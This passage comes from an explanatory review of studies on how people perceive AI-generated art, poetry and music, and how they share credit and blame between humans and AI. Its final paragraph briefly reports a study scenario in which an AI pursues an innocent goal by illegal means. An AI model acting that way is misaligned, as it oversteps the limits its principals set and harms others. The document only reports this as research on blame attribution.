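| 4 | 60% | 64% | 39% | 21.0 points |
| 5 | 60% | 56% | 34% | 16.6 points |

People who loathed AI art still chose an AI picture almost half the time, and four in five of those who did so thought a human had made it. Yet this group was the most accurate of the five on the test, at 63.9%.

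Part of the explanation is that the people who loathed AI art chose AI pictures that other respondents judged human-made 54% of the time, compared with 38% for the AI pictures chosen by AI art's greatest admirers. But even when the two groups had the same AI-made favourite, the people who loathed AI art were about nine percentage points more likely to think a human had made it.

Someone can therefore go on disliking AI art while enjoying much of it, because they assume humans made the AI pictures they like. Their opinion can still be reasonable. The blogger suggests that many of these people are tired of all the bad AI images online, which this test deliberately excluded.

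### Poems and songs

Chen and colleagues found the same link in data from a 2024 poetry experiment by Porter and Machery. Participants read ten poems and rated each from 1 to 7 on 14 qualities. Five were by poets such as Chaucer, Shakespeare and Dickinson, and five were by ChatGPT in the style of other poets. The researchers told 230 of the participants nothing about who wrote the poems, and asked them after each one whether a human or an AI had written it.

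Each extra point a reader gave a poem for quality went with a chance of calling it human that was 11.5 percentage points higher, again holding the reader and the poem fixed. The link was equally strong for human and AI poems. It misled readers because they rated the AI poems higher, at 5.30 on average against 4.18 for the human poems. They judged 61% of the AI poems and 55% of the human poems to be written by a human, which made them slightly less accurate than chance.

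Porter and Machery suggest that readers expect to prefer human poetry. According to Nature Asia, they think readers found the AI poems easier to understand and mistook this for a sign of a human author.

Although the readers rated each poem before saying who wrote it, their liking may not have come first. They knew from the consent form that the study was about authorship, and after the first poem they knew they would be asked who wrote each one. They could easily have formed a view of the author while reading and let it influence the rating.

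Grassini and Koivisto had earlier found a similar pattern with pictures. Their participants liked the AI images more than the human ones, rating them 59 versus 47 on a 100-point scale, but they liked an image less the more strongly they believed AI had made it.

Studies of music are harder to interpret because they don't hold the work fixed. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, listeners heard AI-made songs and believed that humans had composed some of them. Songs that sounded more human were also better liked, with a correlation of .78 across 76 songs. However, songs from one of the two music generators sounded more human than songs from the other, and people liked them more. A well-made song may do better on both measures even if no listener infers anything about its maker from enjoying it.

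In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, 2025), 152 people listened to pairs of tracks, one made by AI and one by a human. In the group that heard the tracks without labels, 34 people preferred the AI track in the calm pair, and 32 of them thought a human had composed it. The researchers suggest that these listeners preferred music they believed to be human. It is just as plausible that listeners who had to decide which track was human picked the one they liked. Three quarters of the whole group thought this AI track was human, which makes the high proportion among those who preferred it less surprising.

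### Four explanations

Chen and colleagues give four reasons why people might both like a work and think a human made it. Several could be true at once.

The first explanation is that people may enjoy a picture more when they suspect a human made it, just as they do when a label says so. In the poetry experiment, naming a human poet instead of an AI program raised ratings by 0.81 points. Readers without labels rated the poems they thought a human wrote 0.89 points higher than those they thought were by AI. These figures are so close that belief could account for nearly all of the gap among readers without labels. But a hunch should affect people less than a definite statement, and the human label also named a well-known poet, so something else probably contributes. The results by opinion of AI art are mixed too. The gap there was largest among people who dislike AI art, as this explanation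 predicts, but it was still 16.6 points among those who like it most.

Another possibility is that people treat their own enjoyment as evidence. They may reason that because the picture moved them and a machine has nothing to express, a person must have made it. People use feelings as information in other settings too. A good mood makes them more satisfied with life in general, unless somebody points out what caused the mood. Some participants gave reasons of this kind, such as "It looks too thoughtful to be AI". Among explanations of pictures that mentioned things like beauty, soul or emotion, 80% came with a judgment that a human made the picture, compared with 50% of all explanations. But such words appeared in only 1.7% of explanations of pictures and 8.5% of explanations of poems, so either few people reason this way or few notice that they do.

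This explanation bears most directly on perceived mind because it depends on people thinking that good art needs a maker who feels or intends something. It would also support the suspicion that, in the mediation studies, liking a picture led people to credit its maker with a richer mind, rather than the reverse.

Liking and belief could also have a common cause. A viewer may sense that someone placed each figure in a painting on purpose, and this impression could make her both like the painting and think a human made it. AI pictures can give the same impression. Recognising a famous work can't be the common cause, since the gap was as large for AI pictures.

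Finally, people may want their answers to be consistent, whichever question comes first. Someone who has just called a poem dull may feel awkward saying that a great poet wrote it. In a 2018 experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues, *Putting the Art in Artificial*, some participants rated images before sorting them into human-made and computer-made, and others sorted them first. Both groups gave lower ratings to the images they thought a computer had made. We would expect this result if people were trying to be consistent, but also if belief and liking influence each other.

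#### An experiment that could decide

Label experiments show that beliefs about a work's maker can change how much people like it. To test whether liking also changes those beliefs, researchers need to make people enjoy a work more without changing the work or hinting at its maker.

Researchers could play cheerful music to a random half of the participants, then show everyone the same pictures. If people treat enjoyment as evidence of a human maker, those who heard the music should call more pictures human. Chen and colleagues propose testing what happens when researchers point out the irrelevant source of the pleasure. Here, that would mean reminding some participants that the music may have lifted their mood. People who were relying on their enjoyment should then trust it less, which should weaken the link between liking a picture and calling it human. If the link exists only because beliefs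 about the maker shape liking, the reminder should make little difference.

The reminder might also change how closely people look at the pictures, so another group should get an equally long message about something else. Some participants should judge who made each picture without rating it. If the music still makes them say "human" more often, a wish to give consistent answers can't be the reason.

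### Blaming AI for bad work

If liking a work leads people to assume a human made it, disliking one may lead them to suspect AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 Amazon reviews that gave a bestselling book three stars or fewer. In about 4.4% of them, reviewers suggested that AI had written the book. These reviewers complained much more about shallow content than the others did (d = 0.90).

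Some of the accusations can't be true, because two reviewers suspected AI in books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Of the 36 accusations that Dibia could classify, seven came with no evidence. Some readers seem to use "AI-generated" to mean "formulaic".

Other reviewers had better reasons for their suspicion. One said that the author of a book on herbs didn't exist and that the photos showed the wrong plants. Suspicion also appeared in 35% of critical reviews of books about generative AI, compared with at most 6% in any other category. Many of the suspected books were self-published, and such books may well contain more AI text.

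These reviews don't show that disappointment causes suspicion. Some reviewers may have suspected AI first and given a low rating because of it. Dibia also looked for suspicion only in critical reviews, so we can't tell how often satisfied readers suspected AI and didn't mind.

### Does good AI work make people see more mind in AI?

When people know that an AI made a picture, they can't credit it to a human. If they take good art as a sign of a mind, seeing what AI can do might make them see more mind in AI. Malecki and colleagues tested this with 470 people in the US. One group saw an AI-made picture with an AI label, another saw the same kind of picture with a fictional human artist's name, and a third saw no picture. The pictures came from a more recent image generator than the abstract ones in Messingschlager and Appel's experiments, and showed a woman in a street, a river landscape or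 a castle in the clouds. Everyone then answered questions about AI in general, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | AI label | Human label | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to feel | 1.40 | 1.48 | 1.44 |
| AI's capacity to plan and control itself | 2.70 | 2.89 | 2.77 |
| Acceptance of AI as an artist | 2.66 | 2.49 | 2.36 |
| Appreciation of the picture | 4.32 | 4.93 | n/a |

Seeing a picture with an AI label didn't make people see more mind in AI. None of the differences in the first three rows was statistically significant, and the study was large enough to detect fairly small ones (d = 0.29). The AI label did lower appreciation by 0.61 points (d = 0.47).

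People who appreciated the AI-labelled picture more were also more willing to accept AI as an artist, with a correlation of .49. Among those who thought a human had made the picture, the correlation was only .07. Malecki and colleagues suggest that AI art may change people's opinions of AI only if they appreciate the art. But people who already accepted AI as an artist may have penalised the picture less for its AI label, which would produce the same pattern.

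When the picture was labeled as AI-made, people who appreciated it more saw AI as only slightly more able to feel (r = .18, about 3% of shared variation) and no more able to plan. People can apparently accept AI as an artist, at least to some degree, without thinking it has much of a mind.

This contrasts with the studies in which people saw more mind in ChatGPT after reading a few of its replies. A reply shows a chatbot responding to what someone said, whereas a picture shows only a result, and most people already knew that AI could produce pictures. Malecki and colleagues also think that seeing one picture may not be enough, and that repeated exposure might have more effect.

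A stronger test would have people pick a favourite from unlabelled pictures, tell some of them that an AI had made it, and then ask how much AI can think and feel. People couldn't easily dismiss a picture they had just chosen, but they might change their minds about the picture instead of about AI. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which people rated an image without knowing who made it, then rated it lower after learning that AI had.

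## Who gets the credit when a person works with AI?

People usually give most of the credit for AI-assisted work to the person, though less than she would get for working alone. They also give the AI system some credit if it did much of the work, but less than they would give a human helper who did the same. This is probably partly because they see the AI as having little agency. Whether they think it can feel seems to matter less, though studies so far have not tested this well.

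### The sale of *Edmond de Belamy*

On 25 October 2018, the auction house Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, though it had expected about $10,000. It had advertised the picture as "not the product of a human mind". Obvious, the Paris art collective that sold it, told reporters that "an artificial intelligence managed to create art".

Many people had contributed to the picture, as Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) explain in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* Ian Goodfellow had invented the type of algorithm used, and three other researchers had developed the version that generated the picture. Robbie Barrat, then 19, had written code for making Renaissance-style images with that version, and Obvious seems to have reused his code with few changes. The algorithm had learned from the paintings of Renaissance masters. Obvious chose the image, printed it,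 marketed it and kept all the money.

Epstein and colleagues wanted to know whether seeing the AI as humanlike changes how people share out credit among the humans. They ran two online experiments in which people read a simplified version of this story with four human roles:

- The artist trains the algorithm.
- The curator picks the final image and takes it to auction.
- The technologist created the learning algorithm.
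- The crowd made the pictures that the algorithm learned from.

In the first experiment, participants read either that the picture had sold at a prestigious auction house or that it had broken copyright law and drawn a fine. They then rated how responsible the AI and each of the four human parties were for the picture. Participants also answered four questions about how humanlike the AI seemed. Those who scored above the median on humanlikeness rated the AI's responsibility at 4.75 on average, compared with 3.03 for the rest (t = 5.12). A t value is the gap between two groups divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 are usually considered statistically significant.

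People who saw the AI as more humanlike also gave more responsibility to the technologist (t = 3.56) and the crowd (t = 5.32), but not to the artist, whose share of the total therefore fell.

The result for the crowd is odd, because seeing a mind in an algorithm is no obvious reason to hold the painters it learned from more responsible. Some participants may have rated everything highly, including how humanlike the AI was. In that case the artist's ratings should have risen too, unless they were already too high to rise much. The experiment can't settle this, because it compares people who already saw the AI differently.

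### Calling the AI an agent

In the second experiment, Epstein and colleagues changed how the AI looked to people. One group read about a tool that a human artist used, and the other read about an AI artist that acted by itself. Participants, who numbered about 320 judging by the reported statistics, rated everyone's responsibility again. They also divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the four human parties. The table shows what changed when the AI was an agent instead of a tool:

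| | Responsibility | Money |
|---|---|---|
| AI | More (t = 2.59) | Not an option |
| Artist | Less (t = 3.38) | Less (t = 5.37) |
| Technologist | More (t = 3.16) | More (t = 4.38) |
| Curator | No clear change | No clear change |
| Crowd | No clear change | No clear change |

Calling the AI an agent therefore moved responsibility and money from the artist to the technologist. The drop in the artist's money was fairly large (d ≈ 0.6). But across both groups, people still held the artist most accountable, followed by the curator, the technologist and the crowd.

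The evidence that the AI itself gained responsibility is weaker than the paper's p-value of .0004 implies. A t of 2.59 with this many people gives a p-value of about .01, or .005 in a one-sided test. The paper may have mistakenly repeated the figure from the result for the artist, where .0004 is correct. A regression in the same paper gives .007 for the AI, so the finding probably stands, but it is the least certain of the five changes in the table.

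The experiment also doesn't show that seeing a mind in the AI changed how people divided the money. As Epstein and colleagues acknowledge, the agent description both used humanlike language and had the AI act more independently. People could have cut the artist's share simply because the artist seemed to do less.

The sizes of the effects suggest that something like this happened. The description changed how humanlike the AI seemed by about d = 0.3, half its effect on the artist's money. If the description had worked only by making the AI seem more humanlike, its effect on the money should have been no larger than 0.3. The four questions may have measured humanlikeness badly, but it is more likely that people also responded to what the artist had done.

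Christie's now seems to prefer language that favours the artist. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) examines Christie's later sale *Augmented Intelligence*, where the artist's name and year of birth headed each lot and the texts mostly presented AI as a tool. The layout appears to be standard on Christie's website, so it may not have been a deliberate choice. Still, the paper points out that a clear human author helps authenticate a digital work and sell it as art.

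### Help from AI and help from a person

People give someone more credit for work done with an AI's help than for work done with identical help from another person. According to UW Tacoma's *Who Made This?*, Arthur Jago and Glenn Carroll found this for work such as writing a business plan, designing a logo and making art.

Carroll told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2022) that a whole team may contribute to a book or artwork that officially has a single creator. People may find it easier to accept a single author when the rest of the team is software.

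Writers also seem to give AI helpers less credit than human ones. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) describes an earlier study in which people wrote postcards to a friend with help from an AI or another person. They were less likely to declare the AI's help than the person's, even though they didn't consider the AI's text their own work.

An experiment cited in *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) seems to conflict with Jago and Carroll's result. Participants judged an author who had help with a short novel. The more the helper did, the less authorship and responsibility participants gave the author, and it made little difference whether the helper was a person or an AI. However, participants gave an AI helper less authorship than a human one.

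The difference might come from how researchers ask the question. If people rate the author and the AI helper separately, they can give the AI little credit without giving the author more. If they have to divide the credit between the two, whatever the AI doesn't get goes to the author.

He and colleagues made people divide it. They surveyed 155 employees of a large technology company, all of whom had used generative AI. Participants imagined writing something for work with a partner, who was either an AI system or a colleague, and said who should be the author after different kinds of help. On the scale, −3 means that the participant is the sole author, 0 means equal authorship and 3 means that the partner is the sole author. These are some of the averages:

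| What the partner did | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Wrote about half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Turned notes into a cohesive text | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Wrote the complete text when asked | 1.85 | 2.47 |
| Wrote the complete text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 |

The AI partner got significantly less credit than the human in 11 of the 17 kinds of help and never got significantly more. The gaps were mostly about half a point, which isn't much on a scale from −3 to 3. Participants were also willing to call the AI the main author if it wrote everything. One wrote that an author must be a person unless the AI alone produced the material.

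The sample is unusual because nearly a third of the participants developed, designed or studied generative AI as part of their jobs. Each question was also about the participant and their partner, so participants may have favoured themselves, as people do when dividing credit for housework. That would raise their own share with either partner, so it can't explain why they gave the AI less credit than a colleague.

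### Does low perceived mind explain the difference?

People may give an AI helper less credit than a human helper because they see the AI as having less of a mind. This is plausible because people link agency with responsibility. If the AI doesn't seem to have planned or intended anything, only the person seems to deserve credit.

Moruzzi (2023), in *Creative Agents*, found that the more agency people saw in a human or an AI, the more they thought it had a right to be considered the author. In July 2021, 161 participants read about a human, an AI or a team of both painting a picture and discovering a vaccine, and rated agency, creativity and authorship separately. They saw less agency and creativity in the AI than in a human doing the same task. When a human and an AI worked together, most participants described the AI as a "tool".

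Those are correlations, and someone who admires an AI's picture could give it high ratings on all three questions. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and Moruzzi thinks people might answer differently now that they can talk to AI systems.

The best evidence that perceived agency affects credit comes from the last two rows of the table above. An AI that wrote a complete text got more credit when it did so unprompted than when asked to (2.48 against 1.85, p = .002). For a human partner, asking made no significant difference. An AI that starts work by itself seems more like an agent, and participants no longer gave such an AI less credit than a colleague. Among participants with an AI partner, 82% called initiative important or very important in assigning credit, against 62% of those with a human partner.

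Another explanation for the result is that someone who asks an AI for a text has to write a prompt, which several participants counted as a contribution. One said they gave the human author slightly more weight for prompting and choosing a model. These participants may think that instructing a colleague takes less skill, or that a colleague given the same request does more of the interpreting.

When participants explained their decisions, they didn't seem to consider whether their partner could feel. He and colleagues sorted the explanations into 19 considerations, such as who had the ideas, who was accountable and how much effort each party made, and none concerned feelings. That may be because the scenarios were about writing for work, where few people expect authors to express their emotions. The results might differ for more personal writing, such as love poems.

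Perceived experience could still affect who gets credit, because a colleague may feel cheated if nobody mentions her, and most people don't think an AI would. One participant reasoned that attribution exists to decide who gets paid, and that machines and typewriters don't get paid. Another treated the AI as they would a person because that seemed fair.

Two other reasons in the survey have little to do with the mind of the AI:

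- **Effort.** Several participants looked at how hard the human had worked, but none considered the effort of the AI.
- **Accountability.** One participant often writes to authors with follow-up questions and wondered how to contact an AI. Publishers reason similarly. He and colleagues quote the journal *Nature*, which doesn't accept language models as authors because authorship "carries with it accountability for the work".

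Accountability may depend on perceived agency, since it makes little sense to hold something responsible if it can't plan or control itself. But it also depends on having an address, a reputation and money to pay a fine, and an AI could seem very clever without having any of these.

Researchers could test this directly by describing the same logo to four groups of people. Each group would read that the designer had identical help from a colleague, an AI, an AI described as making its own plans, or an AI described as feeling pride in its work. Compared with help from the plain AI, the designer should get less credit for working with the planning AI if perceived agency explains the gap between human and AI help, and less for working with the proud AI if perceived experience explains it.

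### What earns a person credit?

A person seems to earn credit mostly by supplying a work's content and by changing what the AI produced. In the survey by He and colleagues, participants gave a partner much more credit for content, such as adding or elaborating ideas, than for form, such as fixing grammar or tone (−1.03 versus −1.94). So a writer keeps more credit if the AI only polishes her text than if it also supplies ideas.

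#### Starting from an AI's idea

Writers can lose a lot of credit for using an AI's idea, even if they write every word themselves. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, some could ask for up to five, and some had no AI. Another 600 people then rated the stories.

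The readers rated the stories before learning whether the writer had used AI. They rated stories by writers who could get five ideas from AI 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful than stories by writers without AI. Usefulness included being suitable for the audience and publishable. Stories by writers who could get one idea also scored higher than those by writers without AI, but by less.

Doshi and Hauser then showed readers any AI ideas the writer had received and asked how much the story reflected the author's own ideas and how strongly the author could claim to own it. On a scale from 1 to 9, writers without AI averaged 7.74. Writers who could get one AI idea scored 1.96 points lower (25.4%), and those who could get five scored 2.40 points lower (31.0%).

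Readers gave less ownership to writers who could get more AI ideas, probably mostly because more of those writers used the AI at all. Of the writers who could get one idea, 82% used the AI, compared with 95% of those who could get five. If readers gave full ownership to writers who had turned the AI down, ownership ratings for those who did use it dropped by about 2.4 points in one group and 2.5 in the other.

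Readers also split the hypothetical profits between the writer and the creators of the AI tool. Writers who had used AI got about 61% if they could get one idea and 59% if they could get five. Around 40% is a generous share for the creators of a tool that contributed three sentences of inspiration, but the question named only two parties, which may have nudged people towards a more even split.

Most readers disagreed that using AI to write a story is unethical (53%, against 36% who agreed) or that it stops the story from being a "creative act" (55% against 34%). But 70% objected to using AI to write a whole story without saying so, and 52% wanted payment for the people whose work the AI's output was based on.

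AI ideas may affect how people judge ownership of a work more than how much they like it. In Messer's experiment, viewers liked a landscape painting only slightly less when the artist had brainstormed with a chatbot. However, a three-sentence idea is a larger part of an eight-sentence story than of an oil painting.

#### Changing what the AI made

In 2022, Jason Allen won a prize at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture of a baroque opera scene. He had written 624 prompts for the image generator Midjourney and then edited the result in Photoshop. The US Copyright Office refused to register the picture because the image from Midjourney was not an original work of human authorship.

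Kamper, Lin and Holyoak, in *Is AI-assisted Creativity an "Original Sin"?*, tested whether ordinary people also think that starting from an AI image spoils what the artist does next. In their first study, 235 students read about Alex, a digital artist who had made a picture either with AI prompts or with ordinary design tools. In both cases, Alex then made a second version by hand. The students compared the two versions and rated, from 1 to 5, how transformative the second was, how far its essence had changed and how much creativity had gone into it.

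Creativity ratings depended far more on how much Alex changed the picture than on whether a human or an AI had made the original. Average creativity was 1.12 when Alex changed nothing, 1.82 for slight changes and 3.49 for dramatic ones. Across all three levels, the students rated versions based on a human picture at 2.20 and those based on an AI picture at 2.08, a gap that was only just statistically significant (p = .026).

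The study probably exaggerates how much the amount of change matters. Each student saw unchanged, slightly changed and dramatically changed versions beside the original, so the differences were hard to miss, and an unchanged picture could hardly score above 1 for transformation. The students also judged only what Alex did after the first picture existed. A student could consistently think that Alex was very creative in Photoshop but deserved less credit for the whole picture because an AI made the first version.

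A second study, with 119 students, varied whether Alex had spent under an hour, 10 hours or 100 hours on the first picture. The time had no significant effect on how transformative the second version seemed, and students sometimes rated it more creative when the first had taken less time. So Allen's 624 prompts might not impress people much, at least when they are judging his edits.

#### Training the AI on one's own work

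Artists can also get more credit when the AI system they use has learned from their earlier work. In *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty*, Khan, Mikalonytė and colleagues (2026) showed 774 people in the UK identical paintings described as made by hand, with a standard image generator, or with one personalised to the artist. People gave the artist more authorship and more credit for the achievement with the personalised generator than with the standard one. But they didn't appreciate the picture more, and they were no more willing to call it "true art".

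Messer did find higher ratings for a picture made in a similar way. The results may differ because the studies described the artist's role differently, or because one result is due to chance. Khan and colleagues had more participants than Messer had in the smaller experiments, so their result on appreciation probably deserves more weight.

Credit and appreciation can therefore change independently. Personalising the AI raised credit but not appreciation. In the story experiment, using AI raised readers' enjoyment and lowered the author's ownership, although readers didn't know about the AI when they rated the stories. Someone might reasonably credit a painter for the twenty years of work behind a personalised generator and still find the new picture dull.

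#### Artists whose work trained the AI

People also want to credit the artists whose work trained an AI. In *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024), participants thought authorship of an AI-generated image should go to the user and the people whose works trained the system. They were less willing to give authorship or copyright to the AI itself or to the company that developed it. These results fit with the crowd's small share in the experiments by Epstein and colleagues. They don't fit with the fairly large share of profits that readers gave to the makers of GPT-4, though Doshi and Hauser's profit question didn't offer a share to the original authors.

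Participants in the survey also made their own AI images. They favoured their own images when deciding who should win a cash prize, but they tended to give themselves less authorship than they gave other users. Perhaps they knew how little they had done, or thought the prize was for the best picture, whoever made it.

### Do people praise and pay AI users less?

Workers who use AI usually get less pay and less respect than those who don't. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies, with 4,956 people in total, in which participants consistently paid workers less if they had used AI. This held across tasks, types of job and forms of payment, both in imagined scenarios and with real money for gig workers. It didn't depend on how good people thought the work was.

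Kim and colleagues point to perceived effort and the worker's perceived agency as explanations. By agency they mean the worker's role in producing the work, which people may doubt without doubting her capacity to think and plan. In *The AI Penalization Effect* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, people paid AI users less because they thought the users deserved less credit. The cut was smaller when an employment contract made it harder to reduce pay.

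This is compatible with Jago and Carroll's findings, because Kim and colleagues compared people who used AI with people who didn't, while Jago and Carroll compared people who used AI with people who had a human helper. Together, the results suggest that people get the most credit for working alone, less for working with AI, and the least for working with another person's help. A study with all three groups would test that order better.

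Evaluators sometimes prefer a worker who uses less AI even if she does worse. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers scored and ranked 20 profiles that differed in accuracy and in how much the person had relied on AI. Accuracy mattered most, but a profile could still outrank one that was 10 percentage points more accurate if the person had relied less on AI. Of the 70 evaluators whose scores showed a significant effect of AI reliance, 69 gave lower scores for more reliance. Workers relied less on AI when their use was visible, apparently because they expected others to judge them as they would judge others.

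People also think less of the character of AI users. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* reports on four experiments with more than 4,400 participants. Jessica Reif and colleagues ran them after employees told Reif that they hesitated to use AI because of what others might think. According to *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), the experiments found that people see AI users as less competent and less motivated. The 2026 paper's own experiment found that some people would give up their own resources to punish someone for using AI.

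The suspicion that people are less motivated when they use AI may be partly right. In the first study by Carson and colleagues, people also reported less intrinsic motivation for works they had made with AI than for works they had made alone, though they may have used AI for the tasks they cared about least.

Some employers give the AI the credit. The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* describes Aubrey, who spent over a year speeding up an expensive medical manufacturing process. Her manager then asked her to present the project to senior leaders as if the chatbot Claude had done the work. One case can't show how common this is, but managers who want to show that an investment in AI is paying off have a reason to talk up its role, much as Christie's did in 2018.

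### Praise and blame for the AI itself

People are reluctant to call an AI an author. UQ SchoolsNet's *Rethinking authorship in the Age of AI* summarises a survey in which many respondents tied authorship to being human and creating something on purpose, and many were unsure whether an AI could count as an author. Their answers also changed when they learned how a text was produced.

Philosophers have a similar disagreement over whether AI can be creative. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) describes the common view that creativity requires conscious intentions. On this view, someone who accidentally knocks paint onto a canvas and makes something beautiful is lucky but not creative. The argument is that calling someone creative is a form of praise, and people deserve praise only for what they are responsible for.

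Pearson and colleagues reject this requirement, partly because people increasingly describe AI as creative. The phrase "creative AI" has become more common in news articles and, since about 2017, much more common in books. They accept that some of these texts may deny that AI is creative. The phrase can also mean AI for making pictures, music or text, as "medical AI" means AI for medicine, so its frequency is weak evidence of whether people praise AI.

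#### Newspaper reviews

Newspaper critics tend to credit the human for AI art they like and blame the AI for art they don't. Loivaranta, Hautala and Lundman (2025), in *Spectrum of creative agencies in AI-based art*, analysed 39 newspaper pieces evaluating art made with AI, published from 1993 to 2023 but mostly from 2018 onwards. The pieces included reviews, reports on art contests and feature articles in papers such as *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and *Helsingin Sanomat*.

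The researchers sorted the articles by who seemed to be the creator. At one end, the artist was the only creator and AI was a tool. Other articles described a collaboration, or an AI that created the work after someone typed a prompt. In one article, the maker, Jason Allen, felt that the AI had taken over. He said that his images seemed "demonically inspired," and later tried to register the copyright as his own.

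Favourable pieces mostly described a human creator or a collaboration. One reviewer praised a portrait by Gillian Wearing as very much her own work, which only "happens to make use of AI". Unfavourable pieces often blamed the AI, and one described its output as "mindless doodlings and droolings". Only one piece presented an AI program as a central creator and clearly admired it. The writer called this robot "gracious and humble".

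Critics who doubted the creative value of AI art argued that AI can only remix what already exists, that it has no feelings or self-awareness, or that it isn't trying to say anything. Some critics cared whether AI has feelings, unlike the office workers surveyed by He and colleagues. This may be because the critics were judging art, while the office workers were assigning credit for workplace writing.

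These reviews can't show whether a critic's view of who made a work affects her opinion of it. She may dislike a picture because she thinks an AI made it, or she may dislike the picture first and then blame the AI. The second would resemble the way people assume that an unlabelled picture they like is by a human. The works also differed, and an established artist who spends months on a project with AI may well produce something better than a contest entrant with a prompt. Because there were only 39 pieces and one researcher did most of the coding, the pattern is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them.

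An experiment could show critics the same picture and the same account of how an artist used AI, then show some of them a glowing review from a panel of judges and others a scathing one. If critics' opinion of a work affects whom they credit for it, those who read the glowing review should attribute more of the picture to the artist, and less to the AI, than those who read the scathing one.

#### Blame when something goes wrong

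The first experiment by Epstein and colleagues gives some support to the idea that people blame an AI more readily than they praise it. When the picture had broken copyright law, people who saw the AI as more humanlike assigned it more responsibility, with a correlation of .50. When the picture had sold at a prestigious auction, the correlation was only .21 and not quite significant. The difference between the correlations was significant (p = .02), but Epstein and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and the difference didn't reappear in their second experiment.

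People don't always blame the AI, either. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants generally preferred to blame the human when the researchers varied how much each side contributed. But in a scenario where someone gave an AI an innocent goal and it pursued that goal by illegal means, they blamed the AI more than the human and saw it as more of a cause. People seem to blame an AI when it chose the harmful step itself, which is again a judgment about its agency, not about whether it can feel.
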